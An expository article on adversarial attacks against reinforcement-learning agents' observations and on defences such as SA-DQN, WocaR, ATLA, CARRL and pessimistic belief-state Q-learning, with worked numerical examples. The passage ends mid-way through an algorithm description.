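# Pessimistic Q-learning and belief-state inference as defences against altered observations in reinforcement learning

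## The problem: acting on observations that an attacker has altered

Pessimistic Q-learning with belief-state inference is a defence for reinforcement-learning agents whose observations an attacker can alter. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to higher numerical rewards. After training, the attacker can make small changes to the observations on which the agent bases its choices, but cannot change the agent's own workings or the world in which it acts. These small changes can make many well-trained agents fail completely.

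Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, first demonstrated this problem on four Atari games. In their Pong example, the agent's paddle misses the ball because of a change so faint that rounding the image to 8-bit brightness values would erase it. At about the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently fooled a different kind of Pong agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, later took a standard Pong agent from 21 points a game, the best possible score, to −21, the worst, without changing any pixel by more than 1/255 of its range.

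*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) proposes a defence against altered observations. The agent works out which true states could have produced an observation, then takes the action whose worst outcome over those states is best.

### How an agent learns which actions pay

The usual model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of moving to state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, a reward function R(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A simple example is a grid with a goal in one corner and traps along the way. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions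 are steps up, down, left and right.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions.

One way to find a good policy is to learn a Q-function. Q(*s*, *a*) is an estimate of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. The exact version, Q\*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

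$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V^*(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \text{where } V^*(s') = \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

V\*(*s′*) is the value of the best action in *s′*. The value of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next, averaged over the states that might come. Q-learning turns this equation into a procedure that needs no knowledge of P. After each step the agent moves its old estimate a little way towards a target built from what just happened:

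$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q(s,a)\bigr), \qquad \text{where } y = R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *y* is the target, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the target that each update closes. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best Q-value at the next state is 5, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target is then 5.5, and the estimate rises to 2.35. During training, the agent sometimes takes a random action, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries. The table of estimates converges to Q\* when γ is below 1 and the agent covers the states and actions well enough (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*). After training, the agent follows the greedy rule, taking the action with the highest Q-value at whatever it observes, as if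 the observation were the true state.

A table works for a grid but not for a video game, which has too many possible screens. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value per action, so a single pass is enough to pick a move. Training keeps the most recent million frames in a replay memory, draws random batches from it, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between Q(*s*, *a*) and the target. The random draws break up runs of similar consecutive frames, which can otherwise cause feedback loops in learning. Most later versions compute the target with a second copy of the network whose weights lag behind, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes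 as slowing down a moving target. Of the seven Atari games tested, the original DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three.

This training does not cover images slightly different from any the game would produce. The Q-values may be accurate on real screens and still rank a bad action highest on a slightly altered one.

### What the attacker may do, and what each side knows

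Zhang and colleagues (2020) formally defined this setting as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a true state *s*. The attacker sees *s* and shows the agent an observation *s̃*, which may differ from *s*. The agent chooses its action based on *s̃* alone, but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state *s*. In their example, a car plans its route by GPS. An error in the GPS reading does not change the car's position, but it can cause the car to steer into a wall. The model also covers the worst case of ordinary sensor noise, where no malicious person is involved.

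A perturbation budget, ε, limits how far *s̃* may lie from *s*. The set of all states within that distance is the ε-ball around *s*, written B_ε(*s*). Most experiments measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, so on Atari a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by one brightness level at once. Without a limit, the observation could carry no information about the true state, and the problem would be trivial. Because distance is symmetric, the agent can also infer that the true state lies within ε of whatever *s̃* it sees.

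Any loss therefore comes from the agent choosing poor actions, because the attacker does not change the dynamics or the rewards. Much work on "robust" reinforcement learning instead studies an agent that sees the true state while an adversary alters the dynamics.

The attacker is better informed than the agent. Sun and Zheng assume a strong attacker that knows the environment and the agent's policy and can attack at every step. At deployment, the agent has only its observations and its knowledge of ε, or of an upper bound on it. It has more information during training, because most work in this area assumes a clean training environment where the agent can see true states and rewards and practise against an attacker it simulates itself. Venkatesh and colleagues, for example, have the agent act on the altered observation but use the true state and true next state in the Q-learning update. This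 is easy to arrange in a simulator, but it is a strong assumption for a robot that has only ever observed the world through its own imperfect sensors.

Neural networks are only part of the problem, although their outputs can jump under tiny changes of input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this with a small grid in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Their agent used an exact table instead of a network and walked straight to the goal without interference, but an attacker who could misreport its position by a single cell made it run into a trap repeatedly. The weakness can therefore lie in the policy itself as well as in the function that computes the values. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) illustrate the policy's weakness in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* with two bridges over a deep valley: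 the short, narrow one is the better choice in clear weather, and the long, wide one is better in fog. Making the Q-function smoother does not by itself make the agent take the wide bridge.

### The attacker's task is also a Markov decision process

Once training ends, the agent's policy π is a fixed function from observations to actions. From the attacker's side it is then just another piece of machinery, and one can merge it with the environment. The result is a new MDP in which the attacker is the one who decides. Its state is the true state *s*, its available actions are the observations in B_ε(*s*), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If the agent's policy may be random, the transition probabilities are

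$$\tilde P(s' \mid s, \tilde s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

In words, the attacker shows the agent *s̃*, the agent acts on it according to its policy, and the environment transitions from the true state *s*. The right-hand side depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice, so the process is Markov. An optimal attack therefore exists under mild conditions, and the attacker can search for it with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's internals, because it can learn by observing how the agent responds.

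Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a learned attacker on simulated walking robots. A four-legged robot called Ant scored about 5,700 points when undisturbed and about 270 under the best earlier attack, which more or less stopped it. The learned attacker made the robot walk backwards, which lowered its score to −872.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when the sets of states, observations and actions are finite, the attacker can compute an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the agent's policy. Their construction also covers agents with memory, provided the attacker's state includes whatever the agent remembers. Otherwise the process is no longer Markov, and the computed attack may not be optimal. This requirement applies to attacks on any defence that keeps track of past observations.

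### PGD, MinBest and PA-AD

When the observations are screen images rather than members of a finite set, each of the attacker's actions is a whole image, and the MDP is far too large to solve exactly. Tests on DQN agents mostly use three attacks that avoid the need for an exact solution.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, comes from work on image classifiers. It starts at or near the true input and takes small steps in the direction that most increases some measure of damage, J. After each step it projects the result back into the ε-ball:

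$$\tilde s_{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(s)}\!\left(\tilde s_k + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J(\tilde s_k)\right)$$

Here β is the step size and Π the projection. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and describes it as the standard benchmark attack. PGD takes many small steps, which lets it find damaging inputs that the older fast gradient sign method, with its single large step, would miss. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Madry and colleagues based their case for PGD on the finding that runs from many random starting points ended at similarly damaging inputs. Sun and Zheng use PGD against a Q-learning agent to search for the observation *s̃* that minimises Q(*s*, π(*s̃*)), the value in the true state *s* of the action the agent takes when it observes *s̃*.

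MinBest, which goes back to Huang and colleagues, has the cruder aim of making the agent less likely to choose the action that is best in the true state. The attack needs a gradient, but a DQN agent's choice flips abruptly between actions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities to compute the attack, and left the agent itself unchanged. With the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 0.001 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they often cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is converted to 8 bits, so an attacker would have to inject it after the image reaches the agent's software.

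Both attacks treat each step separately. MinBest does not account for how bad the substitute action is. PGD uses the Q-function, but a Q-value is the return expected if the agent acts well from the next step onwards, which it will not do if the attack continues. An attacker that plans ahead can induce an action that looks harmless now but leads the agent to a harmful state later.

PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) plans in this way. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021; a different Sun and Zheng from the designers of the pessimistic defence), divides the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, observes the true state and selects the action that the agent should be tricked into taking. The actor, which does no learning, then searches the ε-ball for an observation that makes the agent's network rank that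 action first, by as wide a margin as possible. The director chooses among at most 18 joystick moves, whereas a direct attacker would have to choose among images. The paper proves that a perfect director with a perfect actor is an optimal attacker, though in practice both are approximate.

They compared attacks on ordinary DQN agents, averaging over 1,000 games each. In the table below, MinQ is a gradient attack that pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value, much like Sun and Zheng's version of PGD. "Direct learner" is the attacker of Zhang and colleagues (2021), which must learn to produce whole images.

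| Game | ε | No attack | MinBest | MinQ | Direct learner | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |

The attacker's budget in Pong here is about a twentieth of one brightness level. The direct learner's objective is optimal in theory, but it barely hurt these undefended agents because the same amount of training was too little for so large a search. Claims of robustness are therefore hard to judge from scores alone, since a high score under attack may mean either that the agent is strong or that the attacker searched poorly.

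### Why ordinary partial observability does not cover the case

Even without an attacker, an agent may be unable to see the whole state. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so DQN takes four frames as input. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. An agent that knows these probabilities can use Bayes' rule to combine them with its past observations and actions and calculate how likely each possible true state is.

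If the attacker's strategy never changed, the agent would face a POMDP. Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved this, then fixed the attacker's strategy in their grid and gave the resulting POMDP to an existing solver. The solver found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward. But that policy is suited to one particular attacker, and an attacker who can study it will alter the observations differently. The attacker chooses the probabilities that the agent needs for Bayes' rule, and does so after seeing how the agent will use them, so the agent can rely only on the attacker staying within its budget.

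This order of moves makes the problem a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and replies. The agent leads by fixing its policy π. The attacker follows with its best response, ω_π. Sun and Zheng define the ideal policy π\* as one that does at least as well as every other policy π from every starting state, each against its own best response:

$$V_{\pi^*\circ\,\omega_{\pi^*}}(s) \;\ge\; V_{\pi\circ\,\omega_\pi}(s) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } \pi$$

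V is the expected return from *s* when the agent and the attacker follow the strategies in the subscript. The two sides also differ in what they see. In the cyber-security game of *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021), the defender likewise leads with a partial view, but each side learns the other's action at the end of every stage, whereas the agent here never finds out which observations were false.

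Committing first can change which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a three-state example in which the best policy without an attacker earns nothing once an attacker misreports the state, while choosing actions at random still earns something. McMahan and colleagues use a ten-by-ten grid with lava cells, where the attacker can alter observations only in two unguarded regions. The best route without an attack is worth 3 points, but it passes through one of these regions, where false observations reduce its value to −100. A policy that anticipates the attacker passes between the two regions and still earns 3 points.

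An agent can rarely escape an attack so completely. When the attacker's gain is exactly the agent's loss and both sides may use the whole history, McMahan and colleagues show that the Stackelberg solution coincides with a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own alone. They also show that even approximating the best defence is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the agent's policy may depend only on the current observation, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. Practical defences therefore use approximations. Of the two older families, one penalises sensitivity to small changes of input (regularisation) and the other trains the agent against a learned attacker (adversarial co-training).

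## The rival defences: regularisation and adversarial co-training

Researchers developed regularisation and adversarial co-training between 2020 and 2024, and still sort defences into these two groups. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) name them as the two widely used approaches, alongside certification, which computes a guaranteed minimum return for a trained agent.

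Both families replaced a simpler method from image classification, which attacks the agent during training so that it learns from the altered frames. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues found that this method either made training unstable or added little protection against strong attacks. They cite an early Pong result in which an agent trained this way scored −5 under attack, on a scale from −21 to 21.

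### The SA-DQN penalty

SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), from the same 2020 paper, keeps the ordinary Q-learning update and adds a penalty when the ranking of actions can change inside the ε-ball. For a batch of true states *s*, the penalty is

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_s \max\Bigl\{\max_{\tilde s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\bigl[Q_\theta(\tilde s,a)-Q_\theta(\tilde s,a^*(s))\bigr],\;-c\Bigr\}$$

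Here θ stands for the network's weights, *a*\*(*s*) is the action with the highest Q-value at the true state, and *c* is a small positive constant. The inner maxima give the largest difference, over all observations in the ball, between any other action's Q-value and that of *a*\*(*s*). If this difference is positive, the attacker can change the agent's choice, and if it is negative, the greedy rule picks *a*\*(*s*) throughout the ball. The penalty reaches its minimum once the Q-value of *a*\*(*s*) exceeds every other action's by at least *c* everywhere in the ball.

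Training minimises the usual DQN loss plus a small multiple of this penalty. During training, the agent chooses actions from true states and uses the ordinary greedy target. In the Atari experiments, the penalty was off for the first quarter of the six million frames, and then ε rose slowly from zero to its full value.

The justification is a theorem that the best attack can lower a policy's value by at most a constant times the largest change that any observation in the ball can cause in the policy's action probabilities. For a greedy agent, that change is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no return can exceed 100 times the largest reward. The theorem therefore gives a greedy agent a useful guarantee only if no observation in the ball changes its action in any state, and training can check only the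 states in its batches.

### Interval bound propagation

Computing the penalty requires finding the worst observation in the ball. PGD can search for it but may miss it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a digit classifier that withstood 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts, even though exhaustive search found a permitted change that made it classify an "eight" as a "two".

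Interval bound propagation, IBP, avoids the search by computing limits that no observation in the ball can exceed. It starts with an interval around each input, with centre μ and radius *r* = ε, and pushes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix *W* and adds *b*, the new intervals have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |*W*| is *W* with all minus signs removed. For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval.

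Suppose a tiny network has inputs *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.2. Its hidden units are *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, each followed by a ReLU, and its outputs are Q(up) = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and Q(down) = *h*₁ − *h*₂. With no attack, the hidden values are 0.8 and 0.4, so Q(up) is 1.2 and Q(down) is 0.4. If an attack can shift each input by up to ε = 0.05, each hidden unit has a radius of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so *h*₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and *h*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Both stay positive, so the ReLU changes nothing, and adding the radii again gives each output a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The exact radius is only 0.1, because Q(up) simplifies to 2*x*₁ and Q(down) to 2*x*₂.

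| ε | Q(up) by IBP | Q(down) by IBP | Q(up) exactly | Q(down) exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

At ε = 0.05 the IBP intervals do not overlap, which proves that the agent will choose "up" whatever the attacker does. At ε = 0.15 they overlap and the proof fails, although "up" is still the better action at every point in the ball. The upper limit for Q(up) adds the highest *h*₁, which needs a high *x*₂, to the highest *h*₂, which needs a low *x*₂, even though no single input provides both.

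The excess width in this example is 2ε on each side. In deeper networks it builds up from layer to layer, because the bounds use the absolute values of the weights, so weights of opposite sign can't cancel. Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by bounding the difference between two outputs directly. In the example, Q(down) − Q(up) equals −2*h*₂, which stays below zero at ε = 0.15, so the proof works again.

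IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. Its bounds are often very loose on an ordinary network, but Gowal and colleagues found that training the network against them makes them tight, provided that ε starts at zero and rises slowly. Zhang and colleagues considered plain IBP too loose and unstable for SA-DQN, so they combined it with a tighter method that takes about as much computation as a few forward passes.

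### What RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN change

SA-DQN penalises a change of action even when the two actions are almost equally good. RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weights the penalty by how much the change would cost. If the agent took action *a* in state *s*, and *D*(*y*) is the amount by which Q(*s*, *a*) exceeds Q(*s*, *y*), or zero if it does not, the added loss is

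$$\sum_y D(y)\,\max\Bigl(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D(y)\Bigr)$$

The bars mark the upper and lower IBP limits. In the example above, *D*(down) is 0.8. The loss is zero at ε = 0.05, where the gap between the intervals is just wide enough, and 0.64 at ε = 0.15, where they overlap. If the two Q-values differed by only 0.01, the same overlap would add almost nothing to the loss.

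Neither penalty steers the agent away from places where one mistake is disastrous, such as the narrow bridge in fog. To correct this, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, train a second network, <u>Q</u>, to estimate the return under the worst attack. They call the method WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), and the second network's target is

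$$\underline y = R + \gamma \min_{\hat a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} \underline Q(s',\hat a)$$

where *A*<sub>adv</sub>(*s′*) contains every action that some observation in B_ε(*s′*) would make the current policy choose. Liang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeating the exact version of this update converges to the policy's value under the best possible attack. Training then favours actions that score well on both the ordinary and the worst-case estimate. It also adds a smoothness penalty, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters most.

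WocaR needs no learned attacker and no extra interaction with the environment, because the second network learns from the same stored transitions. But if the bounds are loose, *A*<sub>adv</sub> includes actions that no attacker could induce, just as the overlapping intervals at ε = 0.15 fail to exclude "down". The worst-case estimate is then too low.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, question whether robustness has to reduce clean return. They assume that the best action under the exact Q-function, Q\*, is the same throughout the ε-ball around every state. If so, the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy with one, and agents fail only because their learned Q-functions contain errors.

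A Q-function with a small average error can still be vulnerable to altered observations. Ordinary training reduces the average Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Li and colleagues construct an MDP in which a Q-function can be arbitrarily close to Q\* on average and choose the wrong action in almost no states, yet have a damaging observation within ε of every state. Narrow spikes in the Q-function are enough to cause this, because they barely affect the average but an attacker can search for them. If the largest distance from Q\* is small, the vulnerable states in the same MDP shrink to a band about 2ε wide around the point where the best action changes. Their method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), therefore tries to minimise the largest Bellman error, or Bellman infinity-error. Training uses an approximation because the maximum cannot be computed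 over a continuous state space with unknown dynamics.

Li and colleagues prove that their assumption can fail only within ε of states where two actions tie, or of rare jumps in Q\*. That region widens as ε grows, and an agent may spend much of its time there even if the region is a small part of the state space. The assumption also fails in the 2021 grid where the attacker could misreport the agent's position by one cell. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the method to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that adjusts a policy network directly.

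### Co-training: ATLA and its successors

Co-training teaches the agent to avoid places like the narrow bridge by letting it fail there under attack. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which gives the agent and the attacker a neural network each. One round goes as follows:

1. Freeze the agent. At each step the attacker's network receives the true state *s* and outputs a change Δ. Clipping *s* + Δ to the ε-ball gives the observation *s̃*.
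2. The agent acts on *s̃* and receives a reward *r*. The attacker records *s*, Δ, −*r* and the next true state, and after a batch of such steps PPO updates its network to earn more.
3. Freeze the attacker and let the agent play against it. The agent records the altered observations, its actions and its rewards, and PPO updates the agent's network.
4. Start the next round with both updated networks.

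In the published experiments, the agent and the attacker each received one update per round, so the attacker improved alongside the agent rather than training to completion against one version of it.

During its turn to train, the agent faces a fixed attacker, so its problem is a POMDP and past observations are useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested an agent with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. It was usually more robust than an agent without memory, but only with co-training. On all four simulated robots, the most robust version combined ATLA, the LSTM and a smoothness penalty like SA-DQN's, so regularisation and co-training can work together.

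An agent trained this way has practised only against the attackers it met, so a weak attacker in training can leave its weaknesses undiscovered. PA-ATLA keeps the alternating training but uses the stronger PA-AD attack. Liang and colleagues found that a simulated walking robot trained with PA-ATLA learned to hop on one leg, and suspected that it had adapted too closely to one attacker. Their own WocaR agent lowered its body instead.

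GRAD, a game-theoretic method from 2024, replaces the single current opponent with a pool of past policies. The agent and the attacker each build a pool, and each new policy is a best response to a mixture from the other side's pool, so an agent that learns to beat a new attack must also cope with old ones. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object that game-theoretic defences require heavy computation and assume an attacker is always present, which can make the agent too cautious when there is none.

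PROTECTED, also from 2024, postpones part of the defence until deployment. Training produces a set of non-dominated policies. A policy is non-dominated if no other policy does at least as well against every attacker and better against some. In deployment the agent keeps a weight for each policy and, after every episode, shifts weight towards those that would have done better, so it can adapt to a weak attacker instead of always preparing for the worst one. According to Belaire and colleagues, however, the adaptation took place over 800 complete episodes, and a self-driving car cannot wait until after a crash to adapt. PROTECTED is better suited to settings where a failed episode does little harm and the agent faces the same attacker repeatedly.

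### The objections behind pessimistic Q-learning

One of Sun and Zheng's two objections to these methods is that SA-DQN and WocaR agents choose actions from true states during training but must apply the same network to altered observations once deployed.

SA-DQN's penalty partly addresses this, because it evaluates the Q-function at altered observations. If the penalty succeeds everywhere, the agent chooses the same action from *s̃* as it would from *s*, and the mismatch does no harm. But it cannot succeed when ε is so large that two true states with different best actions can produce the same observation. The penalties for the two states then require different actions at that observation, and no Q-function can satisfy both. The agent's choice should then depend on which mistake would be worse, but SA-DQN's penalty does not account for this, and RADIAL's weights do so only in part.

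Sun and Zheng raise this objection against earlier defences in general, but it does not apply to ATLA, whose agent learns from altered observations. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the true states during its updates, it performed worse.

The other objection is that these defences make too little use of history. If a Pong ball was on the left a moment ago, it cannot now be on the far right, whatever the screen shows. The regularised agents make no systematic use of such constraints, and the SA-DQN agents saw only one Atari frame at a time. ATLA's LSTM receives past observations and actions, but its training doesn't require it to work out which true states remain possible, and what it learns from history depends on the attackers it trained with.

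Regularised agents need little computation once deployed. They use the bounds only in training, then follow the greedy rule with one forward pass per decision. They need no model of the environment, no record of the past and no value for ε. They also do well when ε is small, and Sun and Zheng claim only comparable performance for their own method under relatively weak attacks. At a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues proved for every step of their Pong test games that no permitted change to the screen would alter SA-DQN's action. Inferring the true state could not have protected the agent further in those games, because every observation the attacker could produce led to the same action as the true state.

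## How pessimism works: choosing the action with the best worst case

When two true states with different best actions can produce the same observation, the agent cannot be right in both. The maximin rule chooses between the possible mistakes by comparing their worst outcomes:

$$\pi(\tilde s)=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{\bar s\in B_\varepsilon(\tilde s)} Q(\bar s,a)$$

Here *s̄* ranges over all states within ε of the observation, which include the true state as long as the attacker stays within its budget. For each action, the agent finds the lowest Q-value over these states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

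Suppose four cells, *s*₀ to *s*₃, lie in a row in a corridor, and the attacker can misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent can step forward or take a detour. It observes *s*₂, so the true state may be *s*₁, *s*₂ or *s*₃, with these Q-values:

| Possible true state | Step | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | 10 | 6 |
| *s*₂ | 9 | 5 |
| *s*₃ | −10 | 4 |
| Lowest value | −10 | 4 |

The greedy rule uses only the row for *s*₂ and chooses the step, which is worth −10 if the agent is really in *s*₃. The maximin rule chooses the detour, which guarantees at least 4. But the maximin rule does worse when nobody is attacking and the agent really is in *s*₂, because the detour is worth 5 there and the step 9.

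### CARRL: the rule on top of an ordinary network

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, which applies the maximin rule to a DQN after ordinary training. The network learns from true states with the greedy rule, and CARRL changes only how the deployed agent picks actions. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) added guarantees and further tests.

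In the corridor, finding the minimum only requires checking three states. A robot's sensor readings vary continuously, however, and finding the exact minimum of a ReLU network over a ball is NP-complete. CARRL therefore computes a certified lower bound for each action, a number that the network's Q-value cannot fall below anywhere in the ball, and takes the action with the highest bound.

The bounds come from Fast-Lin, a method for checking image classifiers. Like IBP, it begins by working out an interval for the input of each ReLU. Only a ReLU whose input *z* can have either sign causes trouble, because its output then has a bend at zero. If *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, Fast-Lin encloses the output between two parallel lines:

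$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

Once lines have replaced all the bends, each action's Q-value has a lower bound that is linear in the input, with a constant *c* and one weight *w*ᵢ per input. No search is then needed to minimise it. If the attacker can shift input *i* by at most εᵢ, the lowest point is

$$Q_{\mathrm{low}}(\tilde s,a)=c+\sum_i w_i\,\tilde s_i-\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,|w_i|$$

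A separate εᵢ for each input is useful in robotics, where one input may be a distance and another an angle, and some inputs may be known exactly.

Fast-Lin keeps track of how each hidden unit depends on the inputs, so opposite weights can cancel. In the small network used above to explain IBP, this gives tighter bounds:

| ε | Action | IBP lower bound | Fast-Lin lower bound | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
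| 0.15 | Up | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.15 | Down | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | Up | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | Down | −0.6 | −0.15 | −0.1 |

At ε = 0.15 both hidden units stay positive, so the Fast-Lin bounds are exact. At ε = 0.25 the input to the second ReLU ranges from −0.1 to 0.9, so Fast-Lin has to approximate the ReLU's bend with straight lines, which makes the bounds slightly less precise.

Loose bounds matter only if they change which action ranks highest, which can happen when the bounds are looser for one action than for another. Everett and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with a slower method that gives tighter bounds, in a simulation where a robot must reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. For assumed budgets below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action on more than 99% of steps. The gap between the methods widened for larger budgets because more ReLUs could receive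 inputs of either sign.

### The certificate

CARRL also computes an upper bound, *Q*<sub>high</sub>, for each action in the same way. Together the bounds limit how much the agent can lose by not knowing the true state *s*. If *â* is the action CARRL takes, then

$$0\;\le\;\max_a Q(s,a)-Q(s,\hat a)\;\le\;\max_a Q_{\mathrm{high}}(\tilde s,a)-Q_{\mathrm{low}}(\tilde s,\hat a)$$

The middle expression is the loss from taking *â* instead of the best action in the true state. The agent cannot calculate this loss, but it can calculate the right-hand side, which is the certificate. The bound holds because the true state lies in the ball. The best action in that state therefore cannot be worth more than the highest upper bound, and *â* cannot be worth less than its own lower bound.

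With exact bounds, the certificate for the detour in the corridor is 10 − 4 = 6. The agent actually loses at most 4, in *s*₁ or *s*₂. The certificate is larger because it subtracts the detour's value in *s*₃ from the step's value in *s*₁, although the agent cannot be in both cells. The certificate for stepping, calculated the same way, is 20.

Everett and colleagues distinguish such a certificate from verification, which proves that no permitted change of input would alter the network's decision. The Pong result for SA-DQN described above is an example of verification. Verification is impossible in the corridor because the best action depends on the cell. The agent still has to act, and its operator can learn from the certificate how bad the chosen action could be.

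The certificate relies on the assumptions that the network has learned Q\* exactly and that the attack ends after this step. If the network's values were off by at most α, the certificate would grow by 2α and the choice of action would stay the same, but nobody can guarantee such an α for a trained DQN. The second assumption is needed because Q-values measure the return when the agent plays well from the next step on, whereas a real attack may last the whole episode.

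CARRL recovered much of the return that the ordinary agent lost under attack. On CartPole, a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, an attack with a budget of 0.075 cut the average return from 200 to 105, and CARRL with an assumed budget of 0.1 brought it back to 200. In Pong, the attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL used the known form of this attack to list every position the ball might really be in and find the exact minimum. On both tasks, the best assumed budget was close to the attacker's real one, and larger values lowered the return. In the collision-avoidance task, a very large assumed budget made the robot run away from the other agent and never reach its goal.

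Everett and colleagues attribute this excess of caution partly to the Q-function. Cautious actions can take the robot to positions far from those it visited in training, where its Q-values are unreliable. The experiments also used attacks designed for a greedy agent, so they don't show how well CARRL would perform against attacks designed for CARRL.

### Sun and Zheng's Algorithm 1

Sun and Zheng move the maximin rule into training as well. The simplest version of their method, Algorithm 1, keeps a table of Q-values for true states and actions, with every entry starting at zero. An episode begins in some true state *s*, and each step then goes as follows:

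1. **The agent's policy.** For every possible observation *s̃*, work out the action π(*s̃*) from the current table by the maximin rule.
2. **The attacker's best response.** For every true state *s*, find the observation in its ε-ball that leads the agent to the action worth least in that state. Call this observation ω_π(*s*).
3. **The attack.** Show the agent *s̃* = ω_π(*s*).
4. **The action, with exploration.** The agent usually takes π(*s̃*), but with a small probability it takes a random action.
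5. **The outcome.** The environment returns the reward R and the next true state *s′*.
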